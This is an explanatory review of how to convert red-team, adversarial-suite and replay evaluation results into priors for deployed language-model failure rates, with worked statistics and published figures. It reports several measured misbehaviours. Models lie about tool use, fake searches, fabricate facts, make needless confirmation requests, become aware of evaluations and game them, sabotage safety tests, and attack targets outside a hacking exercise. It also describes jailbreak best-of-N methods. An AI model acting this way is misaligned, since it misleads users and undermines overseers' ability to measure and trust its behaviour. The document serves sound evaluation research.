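# Turning red-team and evaluation failure rates into priors for deployed model behavior

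## Failure rates, priors and why tests differ from real use

AI developers test language models before release through red-teaming and evaluations. In red-teaming, people or other models try to provoke bad behavior. Evaluations are sets of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring what the model does. Both produce counts of failures and trials. Someone then has to use these counts to forecast how often the model will fail in public use, and state how sure they are of the forecast.

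The forecast is for the *deployment failure rate*, or how often a defined failure occurs per unit of real use, for example per 100,000 assistant turns (a turn is one reply from the model). The *test failure rate* is the share of test trials in which the same failure occurs before release. *Exposure* is the number of turns, conversations or whole tasks over which failures are counted.

Prompts, responses and independent trials are easy to confuse when calculating a failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's published model card for Claude 2. Four of 328 prompts drew a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card omits how many of those scored as more harmful. Users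 receive responses, so the per-response rate matters for deployment, and it can't be calculated from the card. Adaptive red-teaming can lead to a bigger mistake, which is to count every probe as a separate trial. Kaur counts a hundred probes as one trial when an expert adapts each probe to the previous reply.

### From counts to a prior

A *prior* is a probability distribution for an unknown quantity, here a failure rate, before a given set of data is observed. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed counts at each possible value of the rate. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the *posterior*, the distribution after the data. These labels are relative to the data set, so a posterior computed from test data can serve as the prior for deployment, which is the prior a release decision needs. The distribution an analyst holds before seeing the test data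 is the *initial prior*, which is usually vague.

Suppose the failure rate is θ and each trial fails or passes independently of the others. The likelihood of y failures in n trials is proportional to θ^y (1 − θ)^(n − y). A Beta(a, b) prior has a density of the same form, proportional to θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + y, b + n − y).

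If a model fails 3 of 10,000 trials, the raw failure rate is 30 per 100,000. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) smooths its counts with the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which amounts to adding half a failure and half a success. This gives Beta(3.5, 9,997.5), with a mean of 35 per 100,000 and a 95% interval from about 8 to 80. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) criticizes the usual normal-approximation error bars, which fail on small samples and shrink to zero width when a model passes or fails every item. It starts from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which would give a mean of 40 here. Both priors are vague, but with only three failures, switching from the Jeffreys prior to the uniform one raises the estimate by a seventh.

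A Poisson model also fits rare failures over a long exposure, with a Gamma(a, b) prior on the failure rate that has mean a/b. After y failures over exposure n, the posterior is Gamma(a + y, b + n). The same example, again starting from half a failure, gives Gamma(3.5, 10,000), and the mean and interval barely change. The Gamma form is more convenient when one unit can contain several failures, or when exposure is measured in hours instead of trials.

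If the test prompts were a random sample of real traffic, and the model had the same tools and grader in testing and deployment, Gamma(3.5, 10,000) could serve as the deployment prior without adjustment. Under that prior, the expected number of failures over the next 100,000 turns is 35, with a standard deviation of about 20. A Poisson count at a known rate of 35 would have a standard deviation of 6, so most of the spread comes from not knowing the rate.

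The difference shows up again in the chance of a clean run. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, take over the software engineer's definition of reliability: the probability of failure-free operation over a stated number of future tasks. For a customer who runs 10,000 turns, the example prior puts that probability at (½)^3.5, or about 9%. Anyone who plugged in the mean rate as if it were certain would get 3%. (The calculation assumes independent turns. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their own model to fresh sessions without memory, because in long agentic work one step's outcome depends on the last.)

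How much is such a prior worth? Its *effective sample size* is the number of real-use observations that would carry as much information as the prior does. Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, give the standard values: a + b for a Beta prior with pass-or-fail data, and b for a Gamma prior with Poisson data. So the example prior is worth about 10,000 turns. (In *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (2019) the Gamma-Poisson entry reads 1/b, because some texts and software define the second parameter as the reciprocal. Check before copying a formula.)

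The update shows why the definition is useful. Suppose the first 50,000 real turns bring 30 failures, a rate of 60 per 100,000. The posterior mean is then 33.5/60,000, or about 56 per 100,000. This is the average of the prior's 35 and the observed 60, weighted by 10,000 and 50,000.

For rare failures, though, the figure of 10,000 can make the prior seem more informative than it is. The standard deviation of a Gamma prior, as a fraction of its mean, is 1/√a, which does not depend on exposure. With a = 3.5, it is 53%. Three failures in a million trials would leave the same relative uncertainty about a much lower rate. The *effective failure count* therefore measures the prior's information in units of observed failures. Here it is 3.5, of which the initial prior contributed 0.5. Neuenschwander and colleagues note a parallel in survival data, where the effective sample size of a prior refers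 to events rather than patients observed.

### Three kinds of pre-release evidence

An *adversarial suite* is a set of test prompts chosen or written because they are likely to make the model fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes several. One collects difficult conversations from real traffic, built around cases that existing models handled badly. Another uses jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. A third replays conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. The card warns that the error rates for all three do not represent production traffic. Developers use such suites to find failures that might appear once in millions of turns of ordinary traffic, and to compare models.

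A *fixed benchmark* is an unchanging set of questions or tasks, used mostly to rank models. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues object that it lacks an operational profile, meaning the distribution of inputs that users actually send. Its distribution of inputs is instead whatever its makers happened to assemble. Kaur compared real user queries with prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, which are adversarial as well as fixed (the kinds overlap). On one text-similarity measure, the benchmark prompts scored 0.19 against each other and 0.055 against 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that would settle whether they do.

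A *replay test*, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, has an unreleased model write the next reply in recorded real conversations. Williams and colleagues sample user turns uniformly from recent traffic, keep each conversation up to that turn, let the new model answer, and run a grader over the answers. The share of flagged answers directly estimates the deployment failure rate. For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and got 34 flags for serious misbehavior, or 0.063%. The effective failure count is therefore about 34 and the relative uncertainty 17%, far better than in the example above, if the tasks resemble what customers will ask for. OpenAI treats the result mainly as a signal about internal use, because internal and external traffic differ.

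Replay can only measure failures that occur above a certain rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts that limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages and leaves rarer failures to adversarial testing. Replay also tests only one reply at a time, and the best conversations to replay are private logs that only the developer holds.

### How a test rate departs from a deployment rate

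The *rate ratio* is a failure's rate in deployment divided by its rate in testing. If the test cases were a random sample of real traffic, the ratio would be near 1. Several factors move it away from 1, some raising it and others lowering it.

Choosing prompts that cause failures raises the test failure rate, sometimes more than a hundredfold. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content on 5.7% of OpenAI's challenging prompts but in only 39 of every 100,000 production turns. The prompts usually come from the failures of older models, so they inflate the rate less for a new model than for its predecessors. OpenAI expected its previous models to do worse than Astra on the jailbreak set because attackers had designed the prompts to beat earlier models. Astra's developers had also trained it against automated attackers, though half the prompts in each set came from an attacker they had kept out of training.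 The ratio of test to production failures measured on the last release may therefore not apply to the new one.

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, lowers the failure rate measured in tests if the model then behaves better. GPT-5.2 can recognize conventional tests. When Williams and colleagues had it sort transcripts of its own behavior into real traffic and evaluations, it labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations.

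It is less clear whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous mentions of a test to more refusals and inflated safety scores. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds the literature mixed. Aranguri and Bloom report that awareness raised refusal rates in Kimi K2.5, while Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff report little causal effect in open-weight reasoning models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who changed models' internal sense of being in a test and found that safety behavior shifted by amounts and in directions that varied between models. OpenAI mentions that a model may also act carelessly because it takes the setting for a toy, which would make the measured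 failure rate too high. The main concern is that awareness makes the measured rate too low, but a forecaster can't assume that it does. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra expressed awareness of a test in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

Uses that no test covers can move the ratio in either direction. Kaur argues that a clean result puts no ceiling on the deployment failure rate without some further assumption linking test prompts to real ones. If a model fails only on one type of request and the test set omits that type, the test will find zero failures in any number of trials, while the deployment failure rate could be anything, depending on how many users send such requests. In the other direction, a test suite may concentrate on uses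 that hardly any customer has. Real use also changes. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied 192 real shifts in user prompts, over time and between user groups and regions, and found that models followed instructions less well as the prompts moved away from those in their training.

The tools and instructions around the model can also make the failure rate in tests higher or lower than in deployment. OpenAI ran many of the Astra evaluations without the safeguards it uses in production, which tends to raise the test rate. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended harm in 18.8% of runs, and in 8.0% once testers added the confirmation policy that users get by default. Williams and colleagues observe that unexpected tool failures often induce misbehavior, so a test environment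 in which every tool works will miss some of it. Small changes in wording can matter as much as tools. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. After the testers rewrote the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

### Wrong location and false confidence

All of these departures can bias the estimate. A separate error is to state an estimate, biased or not, with more confidence than the data justify. The remedy for one problem does little to fix the other.

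Suppose an adversarial suite yields 300 failures in 10,000 trials, while the true deployment failure rate is 30 per 100,000, a hundredth of the test rate. Taken at face value (and ignoring the initial prior's half failure), the counts give Gamma(300, 10,000), with a 95% interval of 2.7% to 3.3%. More trials from the same suite would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate. An analyst who distrusts the suite might use a power prior, which raises the likelihood of the test data to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.01 counts each trial as a hundredth of a trial and gives Gamma(3, 100), with a 95% interval of 0.6% to 7.2%. This interval is much wider, but its mean is still 3% and its lower end is still twenty times the true deployment rate.

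Shifting the estimate by the factor of 100 instead gives Gamma(300, 1,000,000), or 27 to 33 failures per 100,000. This interval is in the right place, but only because the example supplied the factor. A real analyst would have only an estimate of the rate ratio, perhaps a poor one, and the interval doesn't account for the uncertainty in that estimate.

Discounting becomes useful after release, when real counts start to arrive. Suppose the first 100,000 turns produce 30 failures. The undiscounted prior gives a posterior mean of 300 per 100,000, ten times the observed rate, while the discounted prior gives 33. A prior centered on the wrong rate distorts the estimate much less if it is also weak, but this doesn't help whoever had to decide on the release before those counts existed.

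False confidence can also arise when the location is exactly right. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that fails on one of them will tend to fail on the others. The standard correction, which Kaur applies, divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation among their outcomes. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 10,000 trials in the first example count as about 2,900, and the three failures as less than one. Kaur calls this a first-order heuristic and prefers to model the clustering directly. Neuenschwander and colleagues describe a related problem in medicine, where historical controls provide less information than their number suggests because trials differ from each other by an unknown amount.

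The analyst therefore starts by deciding where to center the prior. This involves defining the failure, the unit and the grader, finding out how far earlier tests missed, and converting the new test results to the scale of real traffic. The analyst then discounts the test evidence and, where past releases provide the data, models the rate ratio. Tests that found no failures need separate treatment, and the analyst relies on expert judgment where data are lacking. The analyst records the prior before release so that it can be checked against the first real counts.

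## How far pre-release results have missed deployed failure rates

Measuring how far a test result misses the deployed failure rate requires counting the same failure with the same grader before and after release. Outsiders can rarely do this because the logs are private. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did it for ChatGPT and published both sets of rates.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The team used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team excluded business accounts, API traffic, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results cover ordinary consumer chat.

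Researchers forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates by having it replay conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2. GPT-5, prompted with the definition of each failure, graded the results. They tracked 11 categories of harmful content, such as hate or extremism, and nine of misaligned behavior, such as inventing the result of a tool call. After release, they ran the same graders on real GPT-5.4 replies from the second and third weeks. This is a fair test of whether replay predicts what the graders will flag, but it can't show whether the graders are right. A failure they overlook is missing from both the forecast and the deployed count.

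The team compared replay with two simpler forecasts. One reuses the previous model's production rate. The other converts scores from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's adversarial suite, using a curve fitted to earlier releases. This second forecast covers only nine of the content categories.

For everyday comparison the team divides the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller, so forecasting 10 when the outcome is 20 is a twofold error, and so is the reverse. Their formal tests use the binomial negative log-likelihood. If the graders flag K of N real replies and the forecast rate was p, the score is

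−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. On average, a forecaster gets the best score by naming the true rate. The rule gives most of its weight to common failures. Replay's 2.5-fold miss on fabricated facts, which occurred in 322 of every 100,000 turns, cost it more ground against the previous-rate forecast than a 21-fold miss on a failure with a rate of 35.

The team tested whether replay's average advantage could be luck by flipping the sign of each category's score difference in every possible combination. The p-value is the share of combinations in which replay's average advantage is at least as large as the one observed.

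The forecasts' history affects how much to trust them. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the replay more realistic, and on April 20 they registered a new set. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes. A programming error had made the adversarial-suite forecast too weak, and someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate forecast look worse than it was.

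Replay's forecasts were never significantly more accurate than the previous model's rates (p = 0.64 in March, 0.20 in April and 0.66 after the corrections). For replay against the adversarial-suite forecast, the p-values were 0.13, 0.006 and 0.047, but the team doesn't treat the last as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Only the March forecasts could have informed a decision about the release, and they didn't convincingly beat either alternative.

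### How close the forecasts came

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale across 60 comparisons, covering 20 categories for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold.

The correlation is limited evidence of accuracy because some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every release, and any forecast that gets this ordering roughly right will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for carrying over GPT-5.2's rates unchanged. The median errors are also close, at 1.47-fold and 1.53-fold.

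The two forecasts do miss in different places. These are the seven categories in which at least one of them was off by more than 2.5-fold, in failures per 100,000 turns:

| Failure | Replay forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
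| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Reasoning that it is in an evaluation | 2.7 | 10.3 | 2.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had run a search. Replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would nearly stop doing this, but the rate tripled. Replay did predict almost exactly that lies about tools would triple, an increase that could not be predicted from the previous model's rate.

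Williams and colleagues stress that replay does better on large changes. Replay came closer to the new rate than the previous rate did in eight of the 11 categories whose rate moved by at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the nine steadier categories. This comparison somewhat favors replay, because the previous rate is by definition off by at least 1.5-fold in every category in the first group. Also, nobody knows before a release which categories will move.

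The same caution applies to the best-known result, which concerns the direction of change. Across the three releases, the nine content categories had 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold. Replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 (92%) and the adversarial suite's raw scores for seven (54%). Three of the suite's six misses were for extremism, where every model scored 0%, so the suite gave no direction. Without extremism, replay was right on nine of ten and the suite on seven. On the 14 smaller changes, replay was right eight times and the suite nine. A large rise in a replay test is therefore worth taking seriously, but a small one is weak evidence.

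When a replay rate is used as the center of a prior, the direction of its errors matters as much as their size. The rate ratio for GPT-5.4 had a median of about 1.2 and ranged from 0.67 to 21, and the nine largest misses were all underestimates. For harassment, for example, the pre-release estimate in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) works out to 46.6 violations per 100,000 outputs. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because other safeguards operate in production. The more realistic April replay gave 36.5, but the actual rate was 63.4.

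A forecast also covers only the failures that someone has thought to define. To look for others, the team ran an automated audit over the conversations and registered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would bring no new kind of misalignment more common than about 3 in 100,000. They chose this threshold by assuming that the audit always finds a failure that occurs at least ten times in the sample. In 700,000 conversations, a failure at the threshold rate would occur 20 times on average and has only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new. There is little evidence for the assumption, though. When run on a replay of GPT-5.1, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before release, but that is a single failure and a fairly common one.

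### Errors from the replay and errors from changed prompts

A replay forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because users have started to ask for different things. To tell these apart, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The prompts are then the right ones, so any remaining gap between replay and production comes from the replay environment. The gap between GPT-5.4's failure rates on old and new conversations, both replayed, comes from the change in prompts. (The two errors can partly cancel.)

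Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst miss would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The team suspects the main cause was software, because they had sampled the replies through a different pipeline from the one that serves users. They have since fixed this. By July 2026, replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 gave a median error of 1.2-fold, most of it consistent with noise, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). That figure excludes the error from changed prompts. The pipeline had also changed too much for OpenAI to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened.

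Tool use is harder to reproduce in tests because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on files and services that keep changing. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI staff. They gave this simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. A judge model then compared a real run with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% would be chance. When the model being tested was the same, failure rates in the simulated runs were also close to those in real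 staff traffic.

A model's failure rate can also change during deployment. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions the developer gives the model) may explain part of this. They had sampled old conversations from a long window, and now think that sampling from the most recent weeks would have been better.

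Other researchers find that prompts drift a great deal. Seegmiller and Preum compared sets of prompts from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from people who used ChatGPT for free between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to publication. They used MAUVE, a measure of how much two bodies of text overlap, where 1 means no detectable difference. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other. Earlier and later prompts scored 0.54, and the score fell as the gap in time grew. Prompts from different places scored 0.05. Later prompts tended to be longer and to include more instructions about format.

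They also fine-tuned small models (7 to 14 billion parameters) on earlier prompts, then compared their answers to later prompts with answers from models whose training had included the later period. The models with older training lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. When the training data came from a different group of users, defined by how early and how heavily they used the service, the models lost 88% and won 2%. These figures measure answer quality in small models after narrow training, not how much a frontier model's failure rates change when its users change. The OpenAI results suggest that failure rates can change much less than the text of the prompts does.

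### Forecasts from public conversations

WildChat also allows a direct test of how much old prompts hurt a forecast. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of its conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting rates differed from production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. The error was only modestly larger, even though the WildChat prompts were two to three years old and written for much weaker models. A forecaster using WildChat would have correctly predicted which of two models would fail more often in a category 63.9% of the time.

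This matters most to outside evaluators, who can download WildChat and need only ordinary access to the model. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study covering five OpenAI models and 19 categories, found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate. An evaluator who measures 20 failures per 100,000 replies on WildChat could put the production rate between about 2 and 220 per 100,000. This range is wide, but it is based on the measured errors of earlier forecasts, and it would rule out a claim that the failure almost never happens.

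Outsiders also usually can't see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and some failures are hard to recognize without it. For the misalignment categories, the average error rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold when the chain of thought was hidden from the grader, though that difference could be due to chance. A sample of 100,000 can also miss rare failures. Sheahan and Carroll note that a failure has to occur at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 for such a sample to have a 95% chance of containing even one.

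The forecasts are much less accurate for agents. In six categories that the two authors associate with tool use and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a job, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have at most two user turns, and 3% contain only a greeting. WildChat prompts did elicit calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly the rate seen in production, so old prompts can reveal a new model's quirks, at least those that appear in ordinary chat.

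It is also unclear how well any of this carries over to other companies' models. The WildChat conversations were with OpenAI's models, and only OpenAI's production rates were available for checking. Sheahan and Carroll did run 15 models from four companies on WildChat prompts, and 11 of those models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios. The WildChat and Petri rankings of those 11 models agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.97), but that doesn't show that either method has the rates right.

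### Adversarial rates beside production rates

Replay errors are mostly a matter of a factor of two or three. The rates from adversarial suites are on another scale. Here are GPT-5.4's failure rates on Challenging Prompts, next to its production rates for the same nine categories, from Williams and colleagues:

| Category | Adversarial suite | Production, per 100,000 turns | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
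| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 1/330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1/1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 1/61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 1/146 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 1/276 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 1/182 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 1/350 |
| Help with nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | none |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | none |

The suite rates are far too high, which is unsurprising given how OpenAI chose the prompts. The bigger problem for a forecaster is that the size of the error varies by category. The suite overstates the production rate 61-fold for sexual content and 1,230-fold for violence, so no single correction works for both. Dividing every suite rate by 250, which is about the typical factor, would put violence five times too high and sexual content four times too low. The suite also ranks the categories incorrectly, with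 violence second-highest on the suite but only fifth-highest in production, where sexual content has the highest failure rate.

A separate factor for each category helps if it stays stable from one release to the next, which it only sometimes does. For violence, the suite overstated the production rate by a factor of 800 to 1,280 in all four releases. For hate, the factor was about 1,030 for GPT-5, 420 for GPT-5.1, 120 for GPT-5.2 and 146 for GPT-5.4. Applying GPT-5's hate factor to GPT-5.2 would have produced a forecast almost nine times too low.

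GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts for extremism and nonviolent wrongdoing in OpenAI's suite. In production, the graders flagged it for extremism 4.6 times per 100,000 turns and for nonviolent wrongdoing 11.4 times. GPT-5.2 had failed 7.7% of the nonviolent wrongdoing prompts, yet its production rate was only slightly higher, at 13.2. For extremism, the production rate rose and fell between 0.1 and 4.6 across the models since GPT-5, but the suite couldn't detect these changes because none of those models failed any of its extremism prompts.

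A suite's failure rate can also be wrong for the suite's own prompts if it counts allowed responses as failures. GPT-5.5 failed 13.2% of the hate prompts, more than twice GPT-5.4's rate. OpenAI traced the high rate to requests to translate text containing hateful language, and its policies allow such translations. On a small set of hard prompts, a few mislabeled cases of one type can change the rate substantially.

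Public benchmarks are probably no closer to real use, though nobody has matched their failure rates to production counts in the same way. Kaur found that prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench look little like real user queries, and that the two benchmarks differ from each other about as much as they differ from the queries (0.014 to 0.022 between the benchmarks and 0.014 to 0.020 between benchmarks and queries, on two measures of distance between distributions). An analyst who finds similar failure rates on both benchmarks shouldn't take this as evidence that real traffic would give the same rate.

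### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness probably explains little of the gap in the table above. Challenging Prompts come from real conversations, and OpenAI regards its test suites drawn from such conversations as largely free of evaluation awareness. The problem is a bigger concern for tests written from scratch, which supply much of the evidence about deception and sabotage.

Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A fresh copy of the model judged whether each transcript came from real use or an evaluation. One monitor read the chain of thought for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test, and another looked for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work.

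| Source of transcripts | Judged to be an evaluation | Says it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |

(Scheming means covertly working against the people in charge, and reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task as intended.)

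The "judged to be an evaluation" column shows that the model can recognize a test when asked, but not that it was thinking about this while it worked. The judge's reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. On the capability tests, the model never mentioned an alignment test, even though the judge recognized nearly every transcript as an evaluation.

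Almost all of the pooled 26.8% figure comes from one test, in which the model has a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. That test supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming transcripts, and the model mentioned being tested in 43.7% of them. In eight of the other 14 scheming tests, it never did so. A developer who wants to know whether awareness affects a particular test has to measure it on that test.

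Williams and colleagues had monitors rate how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 50.5 in the scheming tests and 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests, against 0.08 in real use. This suggests that the reasoning affected what the model did in the tests. But the ratings are one model's interpretation of another's stated reasons, and they don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or how much its failure rate changed.

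A forecaster also cannot find the effect of test awareness by subtracting a conventional test's failure rate from a replay's, because the prompts differ too. Isolating the effect requires an experiment that keeps the prompt the same and changes only the model's sense of being tested, as Abdelnabi and Salem did. Their results varied from model to model, so analysts have no general correction factor for awareness to apply to a conventional test.

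## Converting test results to the scale of real traffic

Much of the gap between failure rates in adversarial suites and in production comes from the choice of prompts, but some comes from how failures are counted. The two counts may use different definitions of failure or different graders, or one may be per prompt and the other per reply. Analysts should resolve these differences before making other adjustments, which can't correct for counting the wrong thing.

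### Matching the unit, the failure and the grader

Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability and argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable probabilities, which often they don't. In one published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, one jailbreak method scored 89% and another scored 31%. Theaforementioned second method got one reply to each request. The first got 392 replies to each request, eight at each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the most harmful one. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%.

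Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak, 50 times each, using a setting that makes replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on this model, though with a different grader.

A deployment failure rate per 100,000 turns counts single replies, so a best-of-N score has to be taken apart before it can be used. It is tempting to solve 1 − (1 − θ)^N for θ, but this works only if every request is equally likely to succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the success probability vary between requests according to a Beta(α, β) distribution. For large N, the share of requests that succeed at least once is then about

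1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Take α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that they use in a simulation. The average attempt succeeds 9.1% of the time, but 50 attempts succeed on only about 66% of requests, because some requests almost never work. Solving the equal-probability formula would turn that 66% into 2.1% per attempt, less than a quarter of the true figure. The analyst needs the record of individual attempts, or at least the fitted α and β.

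Sometimes the relevant unit is the persistent attacker, not the turn. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points when using each request's observed rate directly. The ranking of attacks can also depend on the unit. Against GPT-4.1 mini, randomly altering letters in the request did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

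The definition of failure can matter as much as the number of attempts. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated graders the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models under attack. The attack success rates they reported for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. One grader scored harm from 1 to 5, and its success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did. Two graders differed on which model was weaker. One of them, OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged 34 replies from Llama 3 that the annotator did not count as successful attacks, and 32 of these appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Of the 76 red-teaming papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed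 their own.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, shows that a forecast depends on which replies count as failures. When only harmful replies counted, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B failed 1,262 times per 100,000 and Google's Gemma 3N failed 5,361 times. When Broadwater also counted replies that didn't refuse and replies that made no sense, the same models failed 7,821 and 19,504 times.

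Using one grader throughout removes most of these discrepancies, but not all of them. Let α now stand for the true failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues write the rate that a grader reports, on average, as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real failures that it catches and FPR is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable replies. On a suite where 10% of replies are failures it reports 9.1%, which is nearly right. On real traffic with 30 failures per 100,000 turns it reports 127, of which 100 are false alarms. A grader that the developer validated only on hard prompts can therefore be useless on ordinary ones.

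The formula can be solved for α, but the answer is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 0.12% instead of 0.1%, the same 127 flags would imply about 8 real failures. An analyst who can't measure false alarms this precisely does better to forecast what the grader will flag, and to state that the forecast is of flags rather than real failures. The grader's error rates also vary with the model being tested. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail 50% of the time and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, yet it reports failure rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. This happens because the grader misses more failures than it falsely flags on the first system, and does the reverse on the second.

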